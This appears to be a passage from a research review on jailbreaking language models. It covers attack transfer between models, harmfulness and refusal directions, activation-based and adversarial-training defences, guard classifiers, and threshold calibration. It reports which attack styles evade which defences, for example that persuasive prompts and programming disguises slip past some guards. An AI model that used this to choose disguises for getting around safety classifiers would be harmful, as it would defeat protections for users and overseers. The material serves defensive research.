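In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied when a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. They applied 33 attack strategies to 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each of 20 open models. A language model then scored how harmful and helpful each answer was.

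They used only harmless prompts to measure how similar two models are. For each of 10,000 prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in the first model, then did the same in the second. The similarity score is the size of the overlap between the two sets of neighbours, divided by the size of their union. Two models with different activations can still score 1 if each prompt has the same neighbours in both.

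They then checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it succeeded on the other. It predicted success well in all pairs of highly similar models, but only in some of the less similar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator worked better on the original in all three pairs they tried. The imitator was not trained on the original's answers to harmful requests, which suggests that jailbreaks depend on how a model represents text in general and not only on its safety training.

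Each comparison uses the same prompt on two models, so this finding is good evidence that different models share weaknesses, but not that different attack styles share a mechanism. For a developer who wants to borrow attack samples, it suggests choosing ones that worked on a model similar to the one under test.

### Leaving out one attack type

The main evidence against a common effect comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They ran more than 10,000 jailbreak attempts, built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, on five open models. They then trained probes to predict from the prompt's activations whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, scoring a weighted sum of the activations, and others were small neural networks.

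When the training and test attempts came from the same attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and accuracy on the omitted attack was often worse than random guessing. Few probes exceeded 80%. The neural networks, like the linear probes, did poorly on omitted attacks.

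The exception was Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no safety tuning. All the probes did consistently better on omitted attacks with this model. This could be because safety training creates several separate obstacles, which different attacks get around in different ways, but a single exception can't establish that.

A probe can be less accurate than guessing on an omitted attack and still have learned something useful about it. Suppose a probe predicts success when its score is above 0.5. On an unfamiliar attack, three successful attempts score 0.9 and seven failed ones score 0.7. The probe predicts success for all ten, so it is right 30% of the time, even though it ranks every success above every failure. An unfamiliar attack can move all the scores up or down without erasing the difference between them. Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't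 distinguish this kind of shift from a probe whose scores don't separate successes from failures. A developer who has already fixed a threshold will still get the errors in both cases.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' activations, which altered how often the models complied with harmful requests. The features therefore affect behaviour, even if they are specific to certain attacks. They caution that there may still be universal features that these kinds of probe can't detect.

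Two other experiments suggest that a classifier's ability to detect an attack left out of its training data depends on how different that attack is from the ones it was trained on. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, on jailbreak types missing from its training data. It was nearly perfect on three types from one group, because close relatives of each remained in the training data. It was less likely to detect jailbreaks that used more distinct strategies.

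*BASIS* (2026) reports much better results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is asked to process, such as a web page. Probes trained on one of six attack types ranked every injected input above every clean one on all six. This task is easier partly because all six types insert a foreign instruction into the material, so they have that feature in common. The probes also only had to detect the attack, whereas Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict whether it would succeed. A safety classifier's task falls between the two, because it must recognise harmful requests in many disguises but need not predict the model's answer.

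### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A jailbreak could stop a model from refusing in at least two ways. It could make a harmful request look harmless to the model, or it could weaken the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. We can't tell from the refusal feature which of these happened, because harmful requests are usually the ones that models refuse.

Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last marker after the instruction they grouped by whether the model refused. The directions for harmfulness and refusal were quite different, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2.

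To confirm that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "no", which is also a word used to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "yes", while adding the refusal direction left it at "no". So only the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request.

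With both directions in hand, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, mapped three attack styles on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack style | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | present | present |
| Role-play as an unrestricted persona | present | suppressed |
| Rewording by a second model | suppressed | present |
| Request disguised as a programming task | suppressed | suppressed |

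The rewording row is surprising because Yu and colleagues found that the same attack moved activations against the refusal feature. Both results can be true, since Yu and colleagues measured the change from the plain request, and a weakened refusal signal can still be well above a harmless prompt's. They also used a single direction for what Chua and colleagues split into two.

Zhao and colleagues' measurements mostly agree with this map. Suffixes and handwritten templates lowered the refusal signal, sometimes while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and persuasive rewording sometimes made the harmfulness signal negative. An expert who used the analysis tool in *NeuroBreak* (2025) to compare attacks also found that several template-based attacks made the model fail by the same route, while rewritten instructions took a different one.

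Chua and colleagues then built a defence from the two signals by fine-tuning models so that a harmful request activates both directions together. They trained on ordinary harmful requests and no jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreak success rate fell from 47% to 6% for rewording, from 66% to 1% for persuasion, and from 25% to 1% for requests nested inside fiction. For requests disguised as programming tasks, it fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 42% to 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

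Chua and colleagues explain the weak result by noting that their training method strengthens signals a prompt already produces, and the programming disguise produces almost none. By the same reasoning, any perturbation that imitates jailbreaks by weakening a known signal prepares a model only for attacks that act on that signal. Scale may help, since success with the programming disguise fell from 69% to 24% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They did not test attackers who know about the defence.

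### Activation attacks that don't travel

A developer might hope to make one perturbation of the activations and share it, like a set of jailbreak prompts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives a simple argument that this will usually fail. Take a network that turns an input x into activations φ(x) and multiplies them by weights w to get its output:

output = w · φ(x)

A second network can have activations that are a rotated version of the first network's, with weights rotated to match. The two networks then give the same output for every input, so altering the input changes both outputs equally. Adding the same change δ directly to the activations generally changes the outputs by different amounts. The first network's output changes by w · δ, where w is its weight vector, and the second's changes by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation that maps the second network's activations back to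 the first's.

The researchers calculate how much δ harms the second network when the rotation is random and δ is the change that most damages the first. The harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. Its typical size is about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of activations per token, or about 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096. An attack on one network's activations would therefore do almost nothing to the other, even though the two can't be told apart by their outputs.

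Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the researchers also trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and fitted universal perturbations to some of them. Image perturbations worked about as well on the other classifiers, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations worked much worse on the others, and making them larger didn't help.

For language models, they fitted universal soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into the network in place of words. These mostly failed on independently developed models. The contrast with text attacks is less clear here, because it relies partly on suffix results from an earlier study and the soft prompts varied a lot between runs. In a separate experiment on models that accept both images and text, the researchers fitted text suffixes to two models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged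 from 0 to 100%, so text attacks can transfer, but not reliably.

Activation attacks transferred among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on different data. The average cosine similarity between these versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with under 0.05 for independently developed models.

None of this undermines ReFAT, which recomputes the refusal feature from the model during training. The procedure for making the perturbation carries over from one model to another, but each developer has to run it again. A shared library of attack samples therefore has to consist of text or images, unless everyone using it builds on the same base model. In that case, attackers may also be able to reuse perturbations across models. For example, Llama Guard 2 is a safety classifier fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B, so its activations may still resemble the original's. An activation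 attack found on the public chat model might then work on the guard, but the experiments did not include a guard model and so did not test this.

### How both sides can be right

The findings of Yu and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues seem to contradict each other because the two groups measured different things. Yu and colleagues averaged the effect of each attack over many successes and tested whether the average pointed against the refusal feature. Kirch and colleagues tested whether a rule learned from some attacks could separate another attack's successes from its failures.

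An invented example shows how both results can occur. Suppose that two attack styles each shift the activations, and that each shift has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the reversed refusal feature. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03, so 0.4 is far above chance and the refusal feature is clearly involved in both attacks. Yet it accounts for only 0.4², or 16%, of each shift's squared length. If the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, the two shifts have a similarity of only 0.16, even though they share the refusal direction.

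A probe trained on the first style may rely on the other 84%, because those parts predict success just as well in its training data. On the second style, those parts are uninformative or misleading. By contrast, a perturbation that only removes the refusal feature imitates what the two styles share but nothing specific to either.

The refusal feature is also more complex than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Steering a model along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core but also have parts specific to each category. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large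 Language Models* (2025) found sets of up to five independent directions that all control refusal. Removing one average direction may therefore leave others that a different attack could suppress.

### Why a separate classifier may see it differently

Even a perfect account of how jailbreaks stop a model refusing would leave open how a separate classifier treats them. Zhao and colleagues collected prompts that had jailbroken each of three language models and ran them through Llama Guard 3, a guard model with its own activations. They also tried a probe of their own, Latent Guard, which reads the harmfulness signal in the language model under attack. The table shows the share of these successful jailbreaks that each labelled harmful:

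| Language model jailbroken | Classifier | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Handwritten template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99% | 7% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 18% | 91% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 54% |

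Every prompt in the table had jailbroken its target model, but Llama Guard 3 missed at most about 2% of the suffixes and at least 82% of the persuasive prompts. A developer who tested this guard only with suffixes fitted to a chat model would therefore greatly underestimate how often it misses persuasive prompts. The filters that Xin and colleagues tested were also much better at stopping prompts tuned to the target model than requests hidden in programming tasks.

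Latent Guard did much better than Llama Guard 3 on persuasive prompts. It was also more accurate on harmless requests that the language models had wrongly refused, so the improvement did not come simply from blocking more. It still missed between a quarter and more than half of the persuasive prompts, which fits the finding that persuasion can weaken the harmfulness signal itself.

A probe that reads only a model's refusal features is a worse choice for a safety classifier than one that reads its full activations, as an experiment by Yeo and colleagues illustrates. They trained both kinds of probe on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on jailbreaks that had worked. On Llama, the full probe flagged 97% of the jailbreaks as harmful and the refusal-feature probe flagged 34%. On Gemma the figures were 48% and 15%. Yeo and colleagues counted a probe as correct when it labelled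 a successful jailbreak harmless, because the model had responded as if it were, so they scored the refusal-feature probe at 66% on Llama and the full probe at 3%. The test did not include harmless prompts written in the same disguised style, so the full probe may partly have been reacting to unusual wording.

Classifiers that read the response can use a signal that the prompt lacks. Chua and colleagues averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. The harmfulness and refusal signals had returned in answers to role-play and rewording attacks, and the activations grouped with those from answers to plain harmful requests. The signals were weaker for the programming disguise, though still distinct from those of harmless answers. A probe on the response could therefore catch many attacks that suppress these signals in the prompt, but it would need a lower threshold for the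 programming disguise.

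## Training on simulated attacks instead of collected ones

A collection of jailbreaks contains only attacks that somebody has already written, so some researchers have an algorithm generate attacks while they train the defence. These simulated attacks can be texts or, as in ReFAT, changes to the model's activations. Most activation-based defences protect the language model itself, not a separate classifier.

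### The min-max problem

Adversarial training combines a search for the worst attack with training against it. Let f be the early layers of a network and g the later ones, so that the network's output on input x is g(f(x)). With training inputs xᵢ, correct labels yᵢ and network parameters θ, the problem is:

minimise over θ: the sum over i of [maximum over δᵢ of loss(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ)], with the size of δᵢ at most ε

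The inner maximum finds the most damaging change δᵢ to each input, and the outer minimum adjusts the network to label the changed input correctly.

Simulating attacks by perturbing the input works for images, because an algorithm can calculate how a slight change to each pixel affects the loss. Words can't be changed slightly, so a search for attack texts has to try many substitutions and is slow. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) added the perturbation δᵢ to the network's internal (latent) activations instead of to the input xᵢ, replacing f(xᵢ + δᵢ) with f(xᵢ) + δᵢ.

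Casper and colleagues assume that attackers cannot change the activations directly. Training against such changes can still help, because a text affects the output only through the activations it produces. If a jailbreak changes the activations at the chosen layer by less than ε, the inner search could have picked the same change, so the maximum loss is at least as high as the loss on the jailbreak. Training that lowers the maximum therefore also limits the damage from such jailbreaks, including ones nobody has written yet.

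This argument has weaknesses in practice. The search can miss the worst change, and a jailbreak usually adds words, so its activations don't line up one for one with those of the plain request. Some activation patterns can't come from any text, so the network may also learn to resist impossible attacks. Casper and colleagues found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε.

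In one experiment, they trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, as a classifier to recognise passages in which someone is injured. People had written part of the test set to fool such classifiers. Changing deeper activations improved a combined measure of ordinary and adversarial accuracy by just 1.1% compared with changing only the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network.

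The gain was much larger, at 68%, for an image classifier facing 18 kinds of attack left out of its training. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network more vulnerable to those attacks, so training on the wrong simulated attacks can do harm. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of latent adversarial training, in which the inner search looks for a change that produces a particular harmful behaviour. ReFAT skips the search and subtracts the refusal feature. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) subtract only the part of that feature where activations differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. Each of these methods simulates one kind of failure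 at a time.

### Finding many directions without jailbreaks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tried to simulate many kinds of failure at once. Their defence uses *steering*, which adjusts the language model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters, so that the model still refuses when given a jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues start with plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. They look for directions v that produce a large shift Δh(v) in a later layer when added to the activations in an early one. The search maximises:

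average of ⟨u, Δh(v)⟩ − λ × (overlap among the u's + overlap among the v's)

Each v is paired with a target direction u for its shift, and ⟨u, Δh(v)⟩ measures how far the shift goes along u. Because the score is averaged over many requests, v scores well only if it has a similar effect on all of them. The overlap terms are zero when the directions are at right angles, which pushes the search towards directions with different effects.

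The formula uses no jailbreaks or harmful answers, but many of the resulting directions turn refusals into compliance. On average, 62 of 128 directions produced a harmful answer to a given harmful request on Llama-3-8B, compared with 75 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 94 on Mistral-7B. Some directions led to a straightforward answer, some to an answer that began with a disclaimer, and some to a refusal.

The defence is a small neural network that gives every activation pattern a score, with higher scores for patterns that lead to refusal. While the language model runs, the defence moves its activations a few steps in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Where the score is nearly flat, the activations hardly move. Training alternates between two steps:

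1. Inner step: adjust the directions so that the simulated jailbreaks land where the score is nearly flat and the defence would fail to move them.
2. Outer step: adjust the score so that it is steep around those simulated jailbreaks, nearly flat around harmless prompts, and higher for refusals than for anything else.

The next inner step has to find weaknesses in the updated defence. The training data were 1,000 harmful requests, 500 ordinary harmless ones and 500 harmless ones that sound harmful.

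### Simulated against collected attacks

For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained AlphaSteer, an earlier steering method, on Mistral-7B with collected jailbreaks from one attack family, then two, three and finally all six. The table shows StrongREJECT scores, which are an automated judge's grades of how much harmful help the answers give. Lower scores are better, but they are not the share of attacks that succeed. PAIR, like TAP, uses a second language model to reword the request.

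| Attacks used in training | Optimised suffix | Genetic algorithm | Mutated templates | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 |
| AlphaSteer: suffixes | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| AlphaSteer: also genetic algorithm | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| AlphaSteer: also mutated templates | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
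| AlphaSteer: all six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Simulated attacks only | 7.1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.9 |

In the three partial runs, AlphaSteer's average scores on the families missing from its training were 32, 29 and 30. Adding a family to the training greatly improved its score on that family but barely changed its scores on the others. Training on suffixes alone still cut the average for the other five families from 59 to 32, so collected attacks do give some protection against unfamiliar ones.

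The last two rows are the best evidence for training on simulated attacks. Chen and colleagues' method was trained without any jailbreaks, but it scored slightly better on five of the six families than AlphaSteer, which had trained on all six.

Chen and colleagues describe their attack success rates as "mostly below 5%". Of the 18 rates across the three models and six families, 10 are below 5% and the highest is 7.1%. The defence also makes the models refuse more harmless questions that sound harmful. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 7% to 17% on Llama, from 2% to 21% on Mistral and from 5% to 23% on Qwen. AlphaSteer's rates were between 24% and 26%.

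The six families are public attacks from 2022 and 2023, and the main test did not adapt them to the defence. Chen and colleagues then adapted one of them, the suffix attack, on Mistral. The score rose from 7.1 to 12.6 when the search ran against the defended model, and to 15.5 when it also looked for places where the defence's score was flat. Both are still far below the undefended model's 63.3. Chen and colleagues did not adapt the rewording attacks, which were among the hardest to stop.

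### Measuring overlap with real jailbreaks

To check whether the simulated activations resemble real ones, Chen and colleagues took the activations of real jailbreaks from each family and found the ten directions in which they vary most. For a simulated activation h, they computed:

coverage = squared length of the part of h that lies in those ten directions ÷ squared length of h

They then averaged the 20 highest coverage values among the simulated activations. On Llama, this average rose for all six families during training, while the harm scores fell. In a variant whose inner step always pushed the model towards the same opening phrase, coverage rose for only a few families and soon levelled off, and the harm scores stayed higher.

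The measure can overstate coverage because it averages only the best 20 simulated attacks. If a family's real jailbreaks spread evenly over their ten directions and 20 simulated ones all lay along just one of them, coverage would still be 100%. Coverage and safety could also both improve simply because training continues, and Chen and colleagues say they don't intend the measure as causal proof. The measure also requires real jailbreaks from each family, so a developer can't use it to check whether the simulation covers attacks that don't exist yet.

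### One shared perturbation or many

Each direction in this method has to work across many requests, so it is a universal perturbation applied to activations instead of text. The method uses a large and varied set of these perturbations and regenerates the set as the defence changes, rather than picking one to stand in for all jailbreaks.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tested whether the variety matters by training the language model itself to refuse under many simulated changes. On Qwen, the researchers compared training with no simulated change, one direction aimed at a fixed harmful answer, all 512 directions, and the 64 most dissimilar of the 512. The 64 worked as well as the full set, and both did much better than the single direction.

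The next table compares their method with ReFAT, which removes a single direction. It again shows StrongREJECT scores, for an optimised suffix and for an attack that disguises the request as code.

| Model | Attack | No defence | One direction (ReFAT) | Many directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Suffix | 29.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Suffix | 63.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Suffix | 49.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
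| Llama-3-8B | Code disguise | 22.3 | 18.7 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Code disguise | 25.9 | 22.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Code disguise | 23.3 | 18.9 | 6.3 |

ReFAT cut the suffix scores by more than 80% but the code-disguise scores by less than 20%. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that a programming disguise already suppresses the refusal signal. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that some of the many directions made the model answer in code and others made it role-play or switch language.

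Using many directions still left weaknesses. Rewording by a second model scored 11.6 on Qwen and 11.2 on Mistral, the highest scores in the test. The simulated changes are also all added to the activations of a plain request, so they cover only activations near those of the request, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

These experiments suggest that training on a varied set of shared perturbations works better than training on a single strong one. The set also needs to be updated as the defence changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gained little from a fixed pool of ten image patterns, whereas both newer methods generate new perturbations against the current defence.

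### A detector trained without attacks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a separate classifier without any attack samples, collected or simulated. It reads the activations of a model that accepts images and text, and works in three stages:

1. At each layer, a linear probe estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. The probes learn from 100 safe inputs and 100 plainly harmful ones.
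2. The detector keeps the layers whose probes are at least 90% accurate and lists their probabilities.
3. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct such lists, using 320 safe inputs only. An input whose list it reconstructs badly is unlike the safe ones, and the detector flags it as an attack.

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on six public attacks and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe input. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were 0.98 on two of the models and 0.97 on the third.

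One of the six attacks adds a perturbation to an image that makes the model comply with several different harmful texts, much like a universal perturbation. The detector's AUROC on this attack was above 0.99 for every model. Its lowest scores, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88, were on MML, which manipulates the prompt without a perturbation search. Which detector does better can also depend on the attack. On LLaVA, an older detector called GradSafe scored higher than the new one on MML, 0.99 to 0.96, but scored 0.03 on another image-perturbation attack, where the new one scored 0.98.

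AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Liang and colleagues chose a threshold that about 10% of a small set of safe inputs exceeded, which would be a high false-positive rate for a public chatbot. None of the six attacks was adapted to the detector, and Liang and colleagues note that future attackers might deliberately manipulate the internal activations.

Training on plain requests doesn't always generalize this well. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B, a guard model that reads the text itself, blocked 72% of plainly unsafe prompts, but only 50% after a template attack, 20% after a code disguise and 12% when the prompts were in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. One likely reason is that Liang and colleagues' detector only has to detect that the attacked model is processing something unusual, whereas a guard reading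 the text has to identify the unsafe request despite the disguise.

### Evolving attack texts

*DARWIN* applies the min-max idea to text to defend a separate guard model. The attacker is a language model with a pool of attack techniques, which grows from 50 to 200 during training. New techniques come from public sources or from combining and altering old ones, and they enter the pool only if they work on a test model. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguises prompts until the current guard mislabels them or the attempts run out. Another model checks that the disguised prompts still make the same request. The guard then trains on the disguised prompts and the originals.

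The attacker also disguises harmless prompts, which make up most of the training data. Otherwise, the guard could learn that any strange format is a sign of harm. Training with undisguised harmless prompts reduced the share of harmless requests that the guard let through on one difficult test set from 80% to 59%, and training with no harmless prompts reduced it to 25%. The guard caught more attacks in both cases, probably because it blocked more of everything.

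The finished guard caught 95.0% of harmful prompts on average across nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for the model it started from. On JailbreakHub, a test set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the miss rate fell from 19.6% to 4.8%. This is the most direct evidence here that generated attacks can prepare a classifier for human-written ones, but *DARWIN* collected some of its techniques from public discussions, where similar jailbreaks circulate.

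Repeated adaptation accounts for some of the gain. A guard trained once on a fixed set of attacks from the final attacker averaged 89.6%. Another guard averaged 91.7% after facing new attacks every round from an attacker that didn't learn from the guard's responses.

The researchers also kept some attack families out of all training and used them to build a fixed set of test prompts from 30 techniques and 100 harmful requests. The share of these prompts that got past the guard fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end. Training on a fixed pool of 50 techniques lowered it only to 49%. The test prompts were not adapted to the guard, so a determined attacker might succeed more than 26% of the time. In a separate test, attackers could adjust their prompts over as many as 60 tries per request, and a later version of the attacker got past an early guard on 84% of requests.

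### The experiment nobody has published

No published study appears to train or calibrate a safety classifier on universal perturbations alone and then test it on human-written jailbreaks. An early obstacle was the computation needed to generate the perturbations. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) describes generating many universal suffixes for training as infeasible and instead uses suffixes made for individual requests.

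The closest experiment concerns a defence of the language model. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) strengthens or weakens selected parts of the model's attention mechanism. Its researchers trained it separately on each kind of harmful example:

| Harmful examples in training | Average share of attacks rejected | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Optimised suffixes only | 97.2% | 98.0% |
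| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% |

Training on suffixes alone worked about as well as training on human-written jailbreaks, but less than one percentage point better than training on plain requests. The defence probably learned to recognise harmful requests in general, and may have learned little about other attacks from the suffixes. The averages also don't show how well the suffix-trained version did on human-written jailbreaks.

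AlphaSteer did much worse with the same kind of training data. After training on suffixes alone, it scored 27 on mutated templates and about 40 on rewording. Whether suffixes are enough therefore depends heavily on the defence, and neither result necessarily holds for a separate classifier.

Separate classifiers can also catch suffixes and miss other styles, as Llama Guard 3 did with persuasion. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) is a fast prompt classifier that caught all 60 suffix-style prompts in one test. At the same threshold, it caught only 7 of 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, but it caught all 100 when the system decoded them first.

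A proper experiment would train copies of one classifier on the same harmful requests in three forms: plain, with universal perturbations, and inside human-written jailbreaks. It would compare their miss rates on new human-written jailbreaks at the same false-positive rate. The classifier trained on plain requests matters because, as with *AttentionSwitch*, it might do just as well.

The requests in the test would also have to differ from those in training. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes a public set of suffix attacks that pairs different suffixes with the same request. A classifier trained on that set could score perfectly by recognising the request. To avoid this when testing detectors, the researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests and also tested the same requests without the suffixes.

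## Setting the classifier's threshold on attacked samples

After training a classifier, the developer must choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks a text. One way is to score a sample of attacks and pick a threshold that catches, say, 95% of them. Because the sample is finite, the classifier may catch a smaller share of later attacks, even if they come from the same source. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that corrects for this sampling error. It assumes that later attacks come from the same source as the sample, which limits how useful universal perturbations are as stand-ins for unseen jailbreaks.

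### From a target miss rate to a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a rule for choosing any setting whose errors can only fall as the setting becomes stricter. A filter's threshold qualifies, because lowering it never makes the filter miss an attack that it used to catch. For a filter, the rule works as follows:

1. Score n attacks that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
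2. Choose a target miss rate α.
3. Use the highest threshold that satisfies

(number of calibration attacks missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Lower thresholds satisfy the condition too, but they block more harmless requests than necessary.

With 199 calibration attacks and a 5% target, the filter may miss at most nine attacks, because the number missed plus one can be at most 10. The developer therefore sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest attack score.

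This works because the next attack, if it is statistically like the other 199, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the attacks are ranked by score. The filter misses it only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, and the chance of that is 10 in 200, or 5%.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new attack, whose score the developer doesn't know yet. It also limits how low a target a small sample can meet. Even if the filter misses none of the n attacks, the left side equals 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 attacks and a 1% target at least 99.

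The argument requires all 200 attacks to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable. The argument holds however good or bad the classifier is. If the scores were unrelated to harm, the rule would still give a 5% miss rate, but by blocking about 95% of all inputs, including harmless ones.

### What the promise covers

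*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the 5% is an average over both the calibration data and the new attack. If many developers each calibrated on their own 199 attacks, their miss rates would average at most 5%, but some would be higher. If the attacks are independent draws, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across calibration sets, so a developer could easily end up at 6.5%.

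Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, offer a stronger promise. Their method keeps the miss rate below the target with a stated probability, which was 90% in their experiments. The guard is a general-purpose language model that follows a written instruction to answer "block" or "allow". Many such models don't reveal a score, so there is no threshold to adjust, and the method searches for a wording of the instruction that meets the target instead. The table shows results on a public set of prompt injections hidden in other material:

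| Target miss rate | GPT-4o mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o mini: harmless inputs passed | GPT-5.4 mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4 mini: harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 58% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 11% | 86% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 20% | 86% | 18% | 89% |

The miss rate stayed within the target every time, while the plain starting instruction missed 60% of the attacks with the first model and 38% with the second. However, Jawad and colleagues split each dataset at random into calibration and test parts, which makes the two parts exchangeable. The experiment therefore tests the statistical method but not the assumption that calibration attacks and future attacks are exchangeable. They warn that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the guarantee, and that it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Even a 10% target would be far too loose for a filter against chemical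 weapons.

Developers can apply the same rule to each text separately with a *conformal p-value*:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration attacks scoring no higher than x) ÷ (n + 1)

A small p-value means that x looks less like an attack than nearly all the calibration attacks do. For a new attack exchangeable with the calibration set, the chance that p(x) is 5% or less is at most 5%. A filter that passes only texts with p-values of 5% or less therefore misses at most 5% of attacks on average. With 199 calibration attacks, it makes the same decisions as the threshold rule.

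Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use such p-values in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* to detect when prompts come from a new source of attacks. They point out that the guarantee applies to one prompt at a time. A developer who compares a long stream of prompts with the same calibration set can't treat the resulting p-values as independent.

The method can also limit false positives, with harmless inputs as the calibration set. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tried this on classifiers that screen email. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of harmful emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. The assumption is easier to defend here because a developer can sample harmless inputs from live traffic. However, a single threshold generally can't meet targets for both false positives and missed attacks,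 so the developer has to choose which error to limit.

### When every sample carries the same perturbation

Suppose a developer adds the same universal perturbation to 199 harmful requests and sets the threshold by the rule with a 5% target. The filter will then miss, on average, at most 5% of new requests that carry this perturbation, if the requests come from the same population as the 199. For a role-play prompt or a cipher, the miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because scores under a different attack may be distributed differently from the 199 scores used to set the threshold.

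Llama Guard 3 caught nearly all of Zhao and colleagues' optimised suffixes but few of their persuasive prompts. A developer who calibrated it on the suffixes would have found that it already met a 5% target. The rule would have let them raise the threshold, which could only make the filter miss more of the persuasive prompts.

The developer should also keep the requests used to fit the perturbation out of the calibration set. Perturbations usually work best on the requests they were fitted to, so calibrating on those requests would probably make the threshold too strict and needlessly block harmless requests.

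Computing a separate perturbation for each of the 199 requests makes each sample a random request paired with a random output of the same algorithm. The guarantee then extends to new perturbations from that algorithm, but still not to prompts that people write by hand.

### Counting attack styles
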